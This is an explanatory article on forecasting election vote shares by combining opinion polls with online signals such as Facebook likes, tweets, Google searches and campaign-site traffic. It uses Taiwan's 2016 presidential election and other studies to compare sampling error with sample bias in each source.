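# Combining online behaviour with opinion polls to forecast vote shares, and the sample bias of each

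## Vote shares, polls and online signals: the basics

Election forecasting means estimating how an electorate will vote. Since the 1930s forecasters have worked mainly from opinion polls, in which a sample of people are asked how they intend to vote. Social media and search engines now also provide records of what people do online during a campaign, such as liking a candidate's posts, searching for the candidate's name, mentioning the candidate on Twitter or visiting the campaign page. Some researchers have tried to predict elections from these records alone, at first by counting tweets. Others combine the records with polls because they think each source misses or distorts part of the electorate, and that the two may not miss the same part.

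### What a forecast predicts

Most of this work tries to forecast the vote share, the percentage of valid votes that a candidate or party receives. Predicting only the winner is a weaker test, as Taiwan's presidential election of 16 January 2016 illustrates. Three candidates stood: Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party, Eric Chu of the governing Kuomintang and James Soong of the smaller People First Party. According to the Central Election Commission's *Election Summary*, Tsai won 56.12% of the 12,284,970 valid votes, Chu 31.04% and Soong 12.84%. Her victory was easier to predict than the shares. TVBS's *選前兩天，2016 總統大選民調* (2016), a poll the Taiwanese broadcaster took two days before the vote, also lists its eleven earlier results since October, and Tsai led Chu by at least 16 points in every one. Researchers later combined several online signals into a daily forecast of all three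 shares, so online data and polls can be compared against the same official figures.

The usual score for such a forecast is the mean absolute error. For each candidate, take the gap between forecast and result, ignore its sign, and average the gaps:

MAE = (1/C) × Σ |forecast share − actual share|, summed over the C candidates.

Suppose a forecaster had predicted 54% for Tsai, 33% for Chu and 13% for Soong. The result was 56.1%, 31.0% and 12.8%, so the gaps are 2.1, 2.0 and 0.2 points, an average of about 1.4. The average ignores the signs of the gaps because the forecast and the result both add up to 100, so the signed gaps would always cancel to zero. For comparison, Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, gathered more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries and found a mean absolute error of 2.1 points in the final week of the campaign.

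A poll measures opinion on the days of the interviews. Most pollsters ask how people would vote if the election were held today, though TVBS asked about tomorrow. Forecasting from the answers requires an assumption about how opinion will change before election day, and reading a poll as a prediction assumes that it will not change. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) uses a model, developed with *The Economist*, that has one unknown for opinion in each US state on each day of the campaign and another for election day. The model links neighbouring days by a random walk, in which opinion shifts by a small random step from one day to the next. The more days remain, the more steps there are between the latest poll and the vote.

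In the polls that Jennings and Wlezien collected, the mean absolute error was close to 4 points 150 to 200 days before the election, about 3 points at 50 days, and under 2 points on the eve. Part of this decline comes from the larger number of polls late in a campaign, so it overstates how much voters were still changing their minds.

### How a telephone poll works

The TVBS poll of 13–14 January 2016 followed the usual stages. A computer drew telephone numbers by randomising the last four digits. Interviewers rang in the evening and reached 1,197 people aged 20 or over, of whom 206 refused and 991 completed the interview. The refusal rate of 17.2% is a share of the people reached, so it excludes unanswered calls. TVBS had changed its method by the next presidential campaign. Its *選前一個月* (2019) used two lists of numbers, with 517 respondents on landlines and 522 on mobile phones.

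Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters then weight the responses, counting each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person. If people in their twenties made up 16% of the adult population but only 8% of the sample, each of them would count double. TVBS weighted by sex, age and region. 新台灣和平基金會 and 新台灣國策智庫 (2015), a Taiwanese foundation and a think tank that polled 1,069 people that December, also weighted by education. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2020) considers three or four variables too few, since graduates and older adults take surveys more often than others, and it found in its own studies that using more variables gave more accurate results. Weighting corrects the number of young people in the sample, but if those who pick up the phone differ politically from those who do not, it gives more influence to respondents who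 do not represent their age group.

Pollsters must also guess who will vote. *不同抽樣底冊之選民母體與投票母體的輪廓分析* (莊, 林 and 洪, 2022) compares polls from the 2016 election with both the people entitled to vote and the people who voted. In the TVBS poll, 81% of respondents expected to vote. Such answers had run high in 2012, so the pollster lowered this to a predicted turnout of 71.7%, but actual turnout was 66.3%.

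Among likely voters, TVBS found 43% for Tsai, 24% for Chu, 16% for Soong and 18% with no stated choice. To turn these figures into vote shares, a pollster has to decide how to treat the undecided, who will either choose someone or stay at home. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2017) describes the two most common rules in American polling, which split the undecided between the two leading candidates either evenly or in proportion to their support. Many polls drop the undecided and rescale the rest. TVBS used a more elaborate method, discriminant analysis, which finds the traits (sex, age, education, party leaning) that go with each candidate among decided respondents and then assigns each undecided respondent accordingly.

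The choice of rule matters more than one might expect. The table applies each rule to the same interviews. The published percentages add up to 101 because of rounding, so the two splitting rules each divide 17 points.

| Treatment of the undecided | Tsai | Chu | Soong | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them and rescale | 51.8 | 28.9 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| Split evenly between the two leaders | 51.5 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
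| Split between the two leaders in proportion | 53.9 | 30.1 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Discriminant analysis (TVBS's forecast) | 52 | 32 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Official result | 56.1 | 31.0 | 12.8 | |

On the same raw data, the worst rule produces twice the error of the best. Soong, the third candidate, finished below his poll rating, so any rule that gave him no more voters was bound to look good. This result therefore does not show that the proportional split is right. Bon and colleagues found that undecided voters in the 2016 US presidential election followed neither the even nor the proportional rule, and they recommend treating these voters' eventual choice as uncertain instead of fixing it in advance.

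### Random error and sample bias

Even a perfectly executed poll would miss by a little, because a random sample never mirrors the population exactly. This is sampling error, and its size follows from probability theory. For a candidate with true support p and a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at the conventional 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.031, or about 3 points either way. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if pollsters ran the same survey 100 times, they would expect about 95 of the results to fall within 3 points of the true value. The margin for one candidate's lead over another is roughly twice as large. Weighting also increases the margin of error, but many pollsters leave this increase out of the figure they publish.

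Poll estimates are much less precise for subgroups. Pew Research Center puts the margin of error for a group of 160 people at about 8 points, and notes that estimates for young people often rest on fewer interviews than their weighted share suggests. In the TVBS series, Tsai's support among voters in their twenties was 36% on 4 January, 62% on 12 January and 42% on 14 January. Opinion in that group is very unlikely to have changed that much in ten days while her support among all likely voters stayed at 43 or 44%. A small number of heavily weighted young respondents seems a more likely explanation.

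The formula also shows why more interviews help, and how slowly: to halve the margin a pollster must quadruple the sample. But it covers only the luck of the draw. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls, and this holds only if chance is the sole thing that can go wrong. Sample bias is the error that remains however large the sample, because the people counted differ from those who vote. It can come from poor coverage, when the source cannot reach part of the electorate at all, as with voters who have no telephone. It can also come from non-response, when the people who decline to take part lean differently from those who agree. (Respondents may shade their answers as well, which is an error of measurement and adds to the total in the same stubborn way.)

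A poll's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures the random error. If a poll has a bias of 2 points and 1,000 respondents, its typical total error is about 2.5 points. With 4,000 respondents, the published margin of error drops from 3.1 points to 1.5, but the total error only falls to 2.2. With 100,000, the margin is 0.3 points and the total error is still 2.0.

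Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before the vote with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins implied. The polls favoured neither party overall, but polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Polls taken a month before the vote were only slightly less accurate than polls taken a week before, so late changes of mind cannot explain much of this shared error. It is more plausible that pollsters had trouble reaching the same voters and made similar guesses about turnout. In 16 countries with known sample sizes, Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of 1.8 points, where sampling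 alone would have produced 0.7.

Averaging polls does not remove a shared error of this kind. If ten polls all miss the same voters, their average will be stable but wrong, which is why Han and colleagues include explicit terms for shared error in their model. Larger samples do not help either. Pew Research Center found virtually no difference in accuracy between 2,000 and 8,000 interviews in online surveys that anyone could join. The doubling of the margin is also not a fixed rule. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series of blog posts, reports Raphael Nishimura's objection that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than enormous non-random ones, even though their stated margins are larger.

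### What online behaviour records

Online data are an extreme case of the very large non-random sample. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) contrast them with surveys in *TED-On*. A survey researcher defines a population, draws a sample from it and asks each person a question. Researchers who use digital traces, the records that people leave on a platform, do not draw a sample in this way or ask questions. The platform takes the place of the list from which a pollster would sample. Researchers can sometimes collect every trace on it, so there may be no sampling error in the ordinary sense. Even then, the data cover the platform's users rather than the electorate. Some users cannot or will not vote, and many voters never appear on the platform.

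Researchers can record online behaviour without asking questions. People who do not know that a researcher is watching have no interviewer to please, and researchers can see what they do instead of relying on what they report. But someone has to decide what the behaviour means. A person may search for a candidate's name out of enthusiasm, alarm or idle curiosity after a scandal, and a count of searches does not separate these motives. A poll respondent who answers "Tsai" leaves far less to interpret.

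Researchers also cannot treat a set of traces as independent reports from an equal number of people, as Sen and colleagues point out. One devoted supporter can leave hundreds of likes, some accounts belong to organisations or automated programs, and page views often cannot be tied to an account. The margin-of-error formula therefore cannot be used, because the sample size, n, is unknown. Entering 500,000 likes would give a meaningless margin of 0.14 points. Forecasters instead convert the daily counts into an online signal, each candidate's share of the total, and must judge its reliability by other means.

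### Why combine them

Online counts and polls are worth combining partly because they differ in speed, cost and content. Online counts arrive daily and show reactions to an event within hours. A poll takes days of interviewing and costs far more, but it asks about the vote itself and records respondents' age and region, which a forecaster needs to see who is missing. Taiwanese law widens the difference in speed by banning the publication or discussion of poll data in the last ten days of a presidential campaign. TVBS News' *CEC imposes ban on poll data discussion ahead of elections* (2024) reports the ban for the 2024 election, and *Election News Blackout in Taiwan* (2005) describes it for the campaign twenty years earlier. The TVBS poll of January 2016 is marked "internal reference, confidential", so a forecaster outside the company would have had to rely on older figures while new likes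 and searches kept coming in. Combining the sources can also reduce error when their biases run in opposite directions. If polls put Soong 3 points too high and an online signal put him 2 points too low, their simple average would be only half a point too high. If both put him too high, any weighted average would fall between the two errors, and the more accurate source alone would give a better forecast.

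## Turning likes, searches, mentions and page visits into candidate shares

To combine online behaviour with polls, a forecaster has to convert the online data into candidate shares, because polls report percentages while Facebook reports a number of likes and Google a unitless index. *Social Media Would Not Lie* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) did this for Taiwan's 2016 presidential election, using data from Facebook, Twitter, Google and the candidates' campaign websites from 1 October 2015 to election day, 16 January 2016.

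### From daily counts to a 30-day average

One formula covers all the signals. Let a(c, d) be the amount of activity for candidate c on day d. The candidate's share of that day's activity is

share(c, d) = a(c, d) / Σ a(c′, d), summed over all candidates c′,

and the signal on day k is the mean of the latest 30 daily shares:

s(c, k) = (1/30) × Σ share(c, d), summed over the days d from k − 29 to k.

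The signals differ only in the activity that goes into the formula.

| Signal | Activity a(c, d) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Likes on the posts that c published on day d, divided by the number of those posts | Facebook |
| Comments | Comments on the same posts, divided by their number | Facebook |
| Tweets | Tweets on day d that contain one of c's keywords | Twitter |
| Searches | Google Trends index for c's name on day d, within Taiwan | Google |
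| Homepage traffic | Traffic to c's campaign website on day d | Alexa, a web-traffic service owned by Amazon |

The main forecast uses likes, tweets, searches and homepage traffic. Xie and colleagues used comments only to test them as a replacement for likes.

Each like is assigned to the day the post appeared, even if the user clicked a week later, so the count for a recent post is still growing when a forecaster reads it. Xie and colleagues gathered the tweets in real time, but they say only that they retrieved the Facebook posts through Facebook's data interface. If they downloaded the posts after the vote, the totals may include likes that nobody could have counted at the time. The formula also has no value for days when a candidate publishes nothing, because the number of posts is then zero.

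Xie and colleagues retrieved 283,412 tweets using keywords that included running mates, parties and nicknames as well as the candidates' names. A tweet about the Kuomintang therefore counted for Chu, although the party was in government and often in the news for reasons unrelated to his campaign. One of Tsai's keywords, 空心菜 (water spinach, literally "hollow-heart vegetable"), is a pun on her surname that her opponents use to call her empty, so tweets using this insult raised her share. The list contained names in both the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The researchers selected tweets by keyword alone, not by the user's location, whereas they could restrict the Google search data to Taiwan.

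The order of averaging matters more than it might seem. Suppose candidates A and B receive the following likes per post on two days.

| | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 66.7% |
| Day 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25.0% |
| Mean of the daily shares | | | 45.8% |
| Share of the two-day total | 11,000 | 8,000 | 57.9% |

A trails by one calculation and leads by the other. The mean of daily shares gives both days equal weight. In the total, day 1 counts almost four times as much as day 2, because it has 15,000 of the 19,000 likes. Xie and colleagues took the mean of daily shares, which limits the effect of a single viral post, since no day can make up more than a thirtieth of the signal. But it also gives a quiet day, when a few hundred clicks decide the split, as much weight as the day of a televised debate.

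Averaging over 30 days also makes the signal slow to respond. If a candidate's daily share jumps from 40% to 70% on the day before the vote, the average rises by one point. If the share stays at 70%, the average takes 15 days to rise halfway to that level. Smoothing this heavily produces a steadier line but loses much of the speed of online data.

Dividing likes by the number of posts can also change the shares substantially. If A publishes ten posts with 1,000 likes each and B publishes one with 5,000, A has 67% of all likes but only 17% of likes per post. Without the division, a candidate could raise their share simply by posting more. Evidence from Latin America favours the division. *Measuring the performances of politicians on social media* (Brito and Adeodato, 2022) covers more than 65,000 posts by the main presidential candidates in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico on Facebook,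 Twitter and Instagram, starting 300 days before each election. Engagement per post correlated strongly with votes, though the strength differed between countries, while the number of posts had a zero or negative correlation. The negative correlations may arise because candidates who are behind post more to catch up.

However, four elections with a handful of main candidates each are a small sample. A strong correlation also shows only that candidates with more engagement tended to get more votes, not that 40% of the engagement means 40% of the vote. And the average number of likes per post can fall even as a candidate gains likes. If a candidate follows a post that got 10,000 likes with one that gets 2,000, the average drops to 6,000.

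### Google Trends as a measuring instrument

Through Google Trends, Google publishes an index of searches for a candidate's name rather than the number of searches. According to the service's FAQ, Google draws a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. When a user compares several terms, 100 marks the highest point that any of them reaches. A candidate's index can therefore fall because people searched more for something else that day, such as football, even if the number of searches for the candidate stayed the same.

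Much of this doesn't affect candidate shares. The website divides every candidate's searches on a given day by the same total and applies the same scale, and both cancel when the forecaster computes shares. If one download gives Tsai 60 and Chu 30, and a later one gives them 40 and 20 because a new peak has changed the scale, Tsai has two thirds of their combined searches both times. But this works only when all candidates are in the same request, since the website scales each request separately.

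The website limits the number of search terms in a request. For years the limit was five, which was enough for Taiwan in 2016. The three candidates needed four terms because Chu's name is written differently in Traditional and Simplified characters, while Tsai's and Soong's are the same in both. In a country with eight serious parties, a forecaster has to link several requests through a term that appears in all of them. If the shared term scores 50 in the first request and 25 in the second, the forecaster doubles every number in the second, which also doubles the rounding errors.

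Search data are less reliable for minor candidates. Google shows rare searches as 0, so a minor candidate compared with a very popular one may score 0 or 1 for weeks, and rounding can then double a share or erase it. Google also adds random fluctuations to protect users' privacy, which it says are most noticeable for terms with little search interest. In one respect, though, searches are closer to a count of people than likes are, because Google removes repeated searches by the same person within a short period. It also filters out most, but not all, automated searches.

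Searches for a candidate's name may also be for someone else, such as a footballer with the same name. Google's *Refine Trends results by category* describes a filter that can separate searches for "jaguar" the animal from searches for the car manufacturer. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* warns that a search term does not include misspellings, synonyms or plurals. A "topic", by contrast, gathers misspellings and acronyms in all languages. Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, considers topics generally more reliable, and advises users to compare topics only with topics and terms only with terms. Comparing one candidate's topic with another's search term would favour the candidate with the topic.

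### Search shares and votes in 42 elections

Erokhin's *Applying Google trends to analyze electoral Outcomes* (2025) compares search shares with vote shares across an unusually large number of countries, covering 158 candidates and parties in 42 national elections in 2024. He took the daily index for the week before each vote and, like Xie and colleagues, averaged the daily shares.

Shares are undefined on a day when every contender scores 0, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Erokhin therefore replaced each zero with 1 before calculating the shares. His example has two parties and three days.

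| | Party A | Party B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 | 80 | 42.9% |
| Day 2 | 0, replaced by 1 | 0, replaced by 1 | 50.0% |
| Day 3 | 0, replaced by 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Mean of the daily shares | | | 31.3% |

The second day counts as a tie, although the data show only that few people searched for either party. Leaving it out would lower A's share from 31.3% to 21.9%. The replacement pulls contenders towards equal shares when searches are scarce, and it treats a party with almost enough searches to register the same as a party with none. Erokhin acknowledges that the method can overstate a party's share on such days. This problem matters most in small countries and for minor parties, where zeros are common.

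With this adjustment, the correlation between search share and vote share was 0.717. The simple average of the index, without conversion to shares, reached only 0.473. In a regression, search shares accounted for about half the variation in vote shares (R² = 0.515), and the fitted line was

vote share = 3.3 + 0.767 × search share.

A contender with half of the searches would thus be expected to win 41.6% of the vote, and one with a tenth would be expected to win 10.9%. The association is clear, but it gives a poor forecast. The log-likelihood that Erokhin reports implies a root mean square error of about 15 points around the line. Jennings and Wlezien found a mean absolute error of 2.1 points for polls in the final week. The two measures of error are not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

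Part of the correlation may also come from pooling races with different numbers of contenders. The elections in the data had between two and five. In a two-way race, search shares and vote shares both average about 50%, and in a five-way race both average about 20%. Contenders in small fields therefore tend to have larger shares of both, even if searches carry no information about who is ahead. The unadjusted index does not have to add up to 100 within a race, so this effect could explain some of the improvement from 0.473 to 0.717. A comparison with a forecast that divides the vote equally among the contenders would show how much search shares add.

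Erokhin also chose the contenders after the results were known, keeping at most the five with the most votes, a list that a forecaster does not have in the week before an election. Some of the 42 cases are also odd tests of public opinion. Pakistan's president is elected by members of parliament and the provincial assemblies, so members of the public who searched for the candidates had no vote. For Venezuela, the data use the electoral council's figure of 51.2% for Nicolás Maduro, which the opposition disputes. In Rwanda and Russia, the incumbent dominated both the news and the vote.

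Erokhin found no statistically significant difference between regions. The estimated slope was 0.94 in Africa and 0.62 in Europe, but there were too few contenders per region to tell whether that gap is real. He downloaded each series once, on 17 January 2025. Repeated downloads of the same query can give different numbers, so he recommends that later researchers download several times and take the mean or median. He calls the study descriptive rather than predictive, which seems right.

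### Attention or support

These signals may measure only attention, not support, since people also look up candidates they dislike. Google warns users that a spike in searches does not mean a topic is "winning". The distinction may not matter to a forecaster if attention usually rises with support, but when the two diverge, the forecaster cannot tell from the signals alone.

*Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues, 2017) examines Twitter data from the German federal election of 22 September 2013. It argues that earlier researchers had mostly checked whether tweets agreed with votes or polls, and had neglected whether tweets measured something else that happened to agree. Agreement alone doesn't show what tweets measure, just as an ice-cream seller's takings can follow the temperature for most of the summer without being a measure of it.

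They bought data on tweets about German politics from 1 July to election day and kept those by users who had set Twitter to German, which left 1,390,571 tweets from 98,149 users. They counted mentions of eight parties by keyword, by hashtag, by the number of users who mentioned a party, and by positive mentions only. Positive mentions were easier to count because German users had a convention of adding a plus or minus sign to a party's hashtag to show approval or disapproval. The table gives the shares of five parties, calculated from the published counts, and the average error across all eight.

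| | Vote share | Keyword mentions | Hashtag mentions | Positive hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 34.1% | 16.1% | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 25.7% | 17.3% | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| FDP (liberals) | 4.8% | 16.6% | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| AfD (then a new party critical of the euro) | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Pirate Party (focused on internet policy) | 2.2% | 14.0% | 29.1% | 37.6% |
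| Mean absolute error, eight parties | | 7.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 |

The AfD and the Pirates together had 78% of the positive hashtags but 7% of the vote. Using the 2009 result as the forecast would have given an average error of 3.6 points, half that of the best Twitter measure. Jungherr and colleagues report an average error of 1.07 points for the polls. The seven polling errors they list average 1.4 points, but that is still lower than the error from either Twitter or the 2009 result.

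Counting only positive mentions gave worse forecasts than counting all mentions, even though it removes scandals and insults. The hashtag convention was only part of the reason. When the researchers had people code a sample of 6,479 tweets by hand, the average error was 13.1 points, and with an automated method it was 14.8. Removing hostile tweets did not help because the enthusiasts were concentrated in two small parties with very active supporters online. A mention may not express support, and the people who do express support on Twitter may be unlike the electorate.

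The daily figures also suggest that mentions reflect attention. Party support in the polls hardly moved that summer, while mentions jumped from day to day. The Pirates' share of hashtag mentions had a variance of 32.8, compared with 0.3 for their poll rating. Mentions of the CDU and SPD shot up on the day of the televised debate between the leaders. Mentions of the FDP did the same on 15 September, when the party failed to win seats in the Bavarian state parliament, and people went on discussing whether it would fail nationally too. It did fail, so a forecaster who read the rise as growing support would have got the direction wrong. Across parties, Jungherr and colleagues found no consistent relation between daily mentions and polls, either on the same day or with a lag. For the Greens, the same-day correlation between hashtag mentions and polls was negative.

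This was one election, in a country where few people used Twitter, and the researchers note that results might be better where the parties that dominate online also dominate at the polls. Taiwan in 2016 may have been such a case. It also matters what researchers count. In Germany, mentions of Angela Merkel would have overstated the CDU's share by about 40 points, because hardly anyone tweeted about the leaders of smaller parties. Xie and colleagues found that more than 80% of their tweets were news items and did not represent public opinion. They still used the tweet count as a signal, but it seems to measure little more than press coverage.

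### Why likes did better than comments in Taiwan

Unlike a search or a tweet, a like on a candidate's own page shows that the user has come across the candidate's message and pressed a button that means approval, so likes are a more plausible sign of support than anything else in the Taiwanese data. Xie and colleagues tested them against comments on the same posts.

The researchers replaced likes with comments in their combined estimate and kept the other three signals. One day before the vote, the error was 5.42 points for Tsai, 4.86 for Chu and 0.56 for Soong, an average of 3.6. With likes, no candidate's error exceeded 2.59 points. Since nothing else changed, the comparison isolates the effect of the swap fairly well.

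Part of Xie and colleagues' explanation is that liking a post takes almost no effort, so far more people like posts than comment on them. On an average day, users who did both made up less than 1% of the people who liked a candidate's posts, but more than 37% of Tsai's commenters, 15% of Chu's and 12% of Soong's. These figures imply very roughly three commenters or fewer for every hundred likers on Tsai's page, so a comment count reflects the habits of a small, talkative minority.

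The other explanation is that comments can be hostile as well as supportive. The researchers ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the comments. Users who had also liked the candidate wrote mostly supportive words, while those who had only commented wrote a mixture of positive and negative ones. During the campaign, Tsai's page received a wave of hostile comments, possibly from users in mainland China, and each one would have counted in her favour.

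The researchers also observed that comments and likes moved in opposite directions until 14 December 2015 and together after that, which they take as a sign that signals converge as an election approaches. The evidence is thin. If both series are 30-day averages, the period up to mid-December contains only two and a half non-overlapping windows, and two heavily smoothed lines can easily move in opposite directions or together by chance.

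The same caution applies less strongly to the main result. One election with three candidates gives only one comparison between likes and comments, because the candidates' errors must offset each other. The reasons for preferring likes are good and would probably hold elsewhere, but we can't infer the size of the advantage in another country from its size in Taiwan. Likes also have a weakness, since a campaign can buy them.

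### What a forecaster can still collect

Several of these sources have changed since 2016. Amazon closed Alexa's traffic service in May 2022, so a forecaster would need another company's estimates, which would not continue the same series. Twitter, now called X, ended general free access to its data interface in 2023. In June 2024 it stopped showing users who had liked other people's posts, although the number of likes remained visible. In August 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public pages, and offered approved researchers a library of public content instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, including harm to elections, but it does not obviously cover forecasting vote shares.

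These changes affect some signals more than others. Anyone who can see a post can read its like count, which is enough to calculate likes per post, but the comparison of likers with commenters required lists of individual users. Facebook also added reactions such as love and anger in February 2016, a month after the Taiwanese election, so forecasters now have to decide which buttons count as support.

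Search data has become easier to access. *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* (Kalush, 2026) announced a redesign of the Google Trends website that raises the number of terms users can compare to eight. Google (2025) introduced a data interface that uses the same scale for every request. A forecaster with access can add new days to an existing series without downloading everything again, and can compare dozens of parties without linking requests through a shared term. The numbers are still relative, and the newest are two days old.

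In August 2026 Google still described the interface as an alpha test and was asking developers to apply for access. Its data also go back only 1,800 days, a little under five years. A forecaster working on Taiwan's January 2028 presidential election could use it to compare searches with votes in January 2024, but not in 2020 or 2016. One earlier election is very little evidence of how far search shares tend to differ from vote shares.

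## Estimating who is missing from online data and from polls

Shares of likes would be a poor forecast of vote shares if some candidates' supporters were more likely to click "like" than others', even if everyone who liked a candidate's posts voted for that candidate. Polls have the same problem when some candidates' supporters are more likely to answer the phone. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula for this error that applies to both, so a forecaster can compare two million likers and a thousand interviews on the same scale.

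### One formula for both sources

Give each voter two numbers. X is 1 if the person votes for candidate A and 0 if not. R is 1 if the source counts the person and 0 if not. If the source counts a fraction f of all voters, A's share among the people counted is the average of R × X over the whole electorate, divided by f. Subtracting A's true share leaves the covariance of R and X, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

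error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being counted and voting for A, and σ is the standard deviation of the vote, which is √(p(1 − p)) if A's true share is p, or about 0.5 in a close two-way race. The formula follows from algebra and does not require a random sample. But it assumes that the source records each person's vote correctly, which is much safer to assume for answers to a pollster than for likes.

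Suppose that 2 million of 10 million voters have liked posts by the candidate they support, and that the race is a tie.

| | Liked a post | Did not | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters for A | 1.1 million | 3.9 million | 5 million |
| Other voters | 0.9 million | 4.1 million | 5 million |
| A's share | 55% | 48.75% | 50% |

The likers are a fifth of the electorate, so √((1 − f)/f) is √(0.8/0.2) = 2. The correlation is 0.05, which here means that 22% of A's supporters clicked, compared with 18% of other voters. The error is 0.05 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 points. Even this small correlation makes data from 2 million people only about as accurate as a random sample of 100 voters, whose standard error is 0.5/√100, also 5 points. Meng calls this 100 the effective sample size, and it is roughly f/((1 − f) × ρ²).

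For a poll of 1,000 people from the same electorate, f is 0.0001 and the multiplier is 100 instead of 2, so the poll is far more sensitive to any correlation. Random selection limits this error by keeping ρ at a typical size of 1/√N, where N is the number of voters. With 10 million voters, ρ is about 0.0003 and the error is 1.6 points, the ordinary standard error for 1,000 interviews. But if non-response raises the correlation to just 0.001, the poll is also 5 points off.

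It is therefore misleading to compare the correlations of two sources that differ greatly in size. The poll with ρ = 0.001 would contain 550 supporters of A and 450 others, the same 11 to 9 ratio as among the likers. The same identity can be rearranged into a form that is easier to read:

error = (1 − f) × (A's share among the people counted − A's share among the people missed).

For the likes, the error is 0.8 × (55 − 48.75) = 5 points. For the poll, 1 − f is practically 1, so the error is practically the whole gap between the people who answered and everyone else. Size reduces the error by raising f. A source that counted 95% of voters would have an error of only a twentieth of the gap, but no online signal comes near that coverage.

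Meng applies his formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that all the late polls together might have contained answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else had answered, the combined polls would have been about as informative as a random sample of 400. Their margin of error would have been 5 points, while the usual formula would have given 0.06 points. He calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He also finds that, for a fixed correlation and a fixed fraction of the population, the error grows with the square root of the population when measured in units of the standard error of a random sample of the same size. This is because the error in percentage points stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

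*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had used Meng's framework to criticise two very large US surveys on COVID-19 vaccination. It points out that the correlation covers only who is in the sample, so it leaves out other kinds of survey error. It also argues that the correlation cannot show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. That seems right. If likes overstate A's support by 5 points every week, a rise of 2 points in A's share of likes is still a rise of 2 points in support. A forecaster who knows the level of support from another source can therefore use a badly biased signal, provided the bias stays constant.

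### Who is online, and who is active there

Only people who use the internet can appear in online data. Xie and colleagues cite a usage report showing that by 2015, more than 90% of Taiwan residents aged 20 to 45 had used the internet, as had over 80% of those aged 45 to 55, but only 49.5% of those over 55. The gap has probably narrowed a good deal since then, if only because most people who were 45 to 55 in 2015 are now over 55 and are unlikely to have stopped using the internet.

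Lack of access alone would not have caused a very large error even in 2016. If people over 55 made up a third of voters, those without internet access would have been about 17% of the electorate. If their support for Tsai was 10 points lower than everyone else's, leaving them out would have overstated her share by 1.7 points. But this calculation assumes that everyone with access leaves a trace. Most people never like a candidate's post or visit a campaign page, so the people missing from the data are mostly internet users who did neither.

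Mellon and Prosser (2017) used a random sample of the British population to compare Twitter and Facebook users with everyone else, and found substantial differences in age, gender, education, turnout and vote choice. Users were younger and better educated, and paid more attention to politics. However, most of the political differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. A forecaster who knows these three things about users could therefore remove much of the bias by weighting, but a daily total of likes or searches does not include this information.

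The bias also differs between platforms. In *Representativeness of social media in Great Britain*, Blank and Lutz compared the users of Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter, Pinterest, Google+ and Instagram. Age and socioeconomic status helped explain who used several of the platforms, though not all. None had a representative set of users. Adding a second platform may therefore bring in some of the people the first misses, but may also bring in more of the same people.

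Social media users can lean heavily towards one party, and the lean can change between elections. At the 2015 general election, Labour led the Conservatives by 37% to 31% among Twitter users, according to British Election Study figures reported in Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible*. Among people who did not use Twitter, the Conservatives led by 38% to 31%. If a fifth of voters had been on Twitter, a perfect count of how its users voted would have overstated Labour's share by 4.8 points (0.8 × the 6-point gap between users and non-users) and picked the wrong winner. By 2017 the lean to Labour had grown considerably, so a forecaster who subtracted the 2015 bias would have corrected too little.

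These figures describe people with accounts, but online signals record what those accounts do. Grant Blank, in an interview with Policy & Internet, says that Twitter's users are not a random sample of anything and that tweets are even less representative. FTI Consulting's *Unmasking the keyboard warrior* cites Pew Research Center data in which the most prolific 10% of American users wrote 80% of the tweets. On average, a user in that group therefore wrote 36 times as many tweets as a user outside it. If 60% of the prolific group supported party A and the other users were evenly split, A's supporters would make up 51% of users but write 58% of the tweets.

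In Meng's extension of his formula to weighted data, uneven weights increase the factor that multiplies the correlation to give the error. Counting tweets is in effect a survey that weights people by how much they write. Nobody chose these weights to reduce bias, as pollsters do with theirs.

Likes per post are less exposed to this problem, because each account can like a post only once. A fan who likes everything a candidate publishes adds one to the average, which is the most one account can add. A supporter who likes one post in ten adds a tenth, so devoted fans still count for more. This may be another reason why likes did better than comments in Taiwan, since one person can leave any number of comments.

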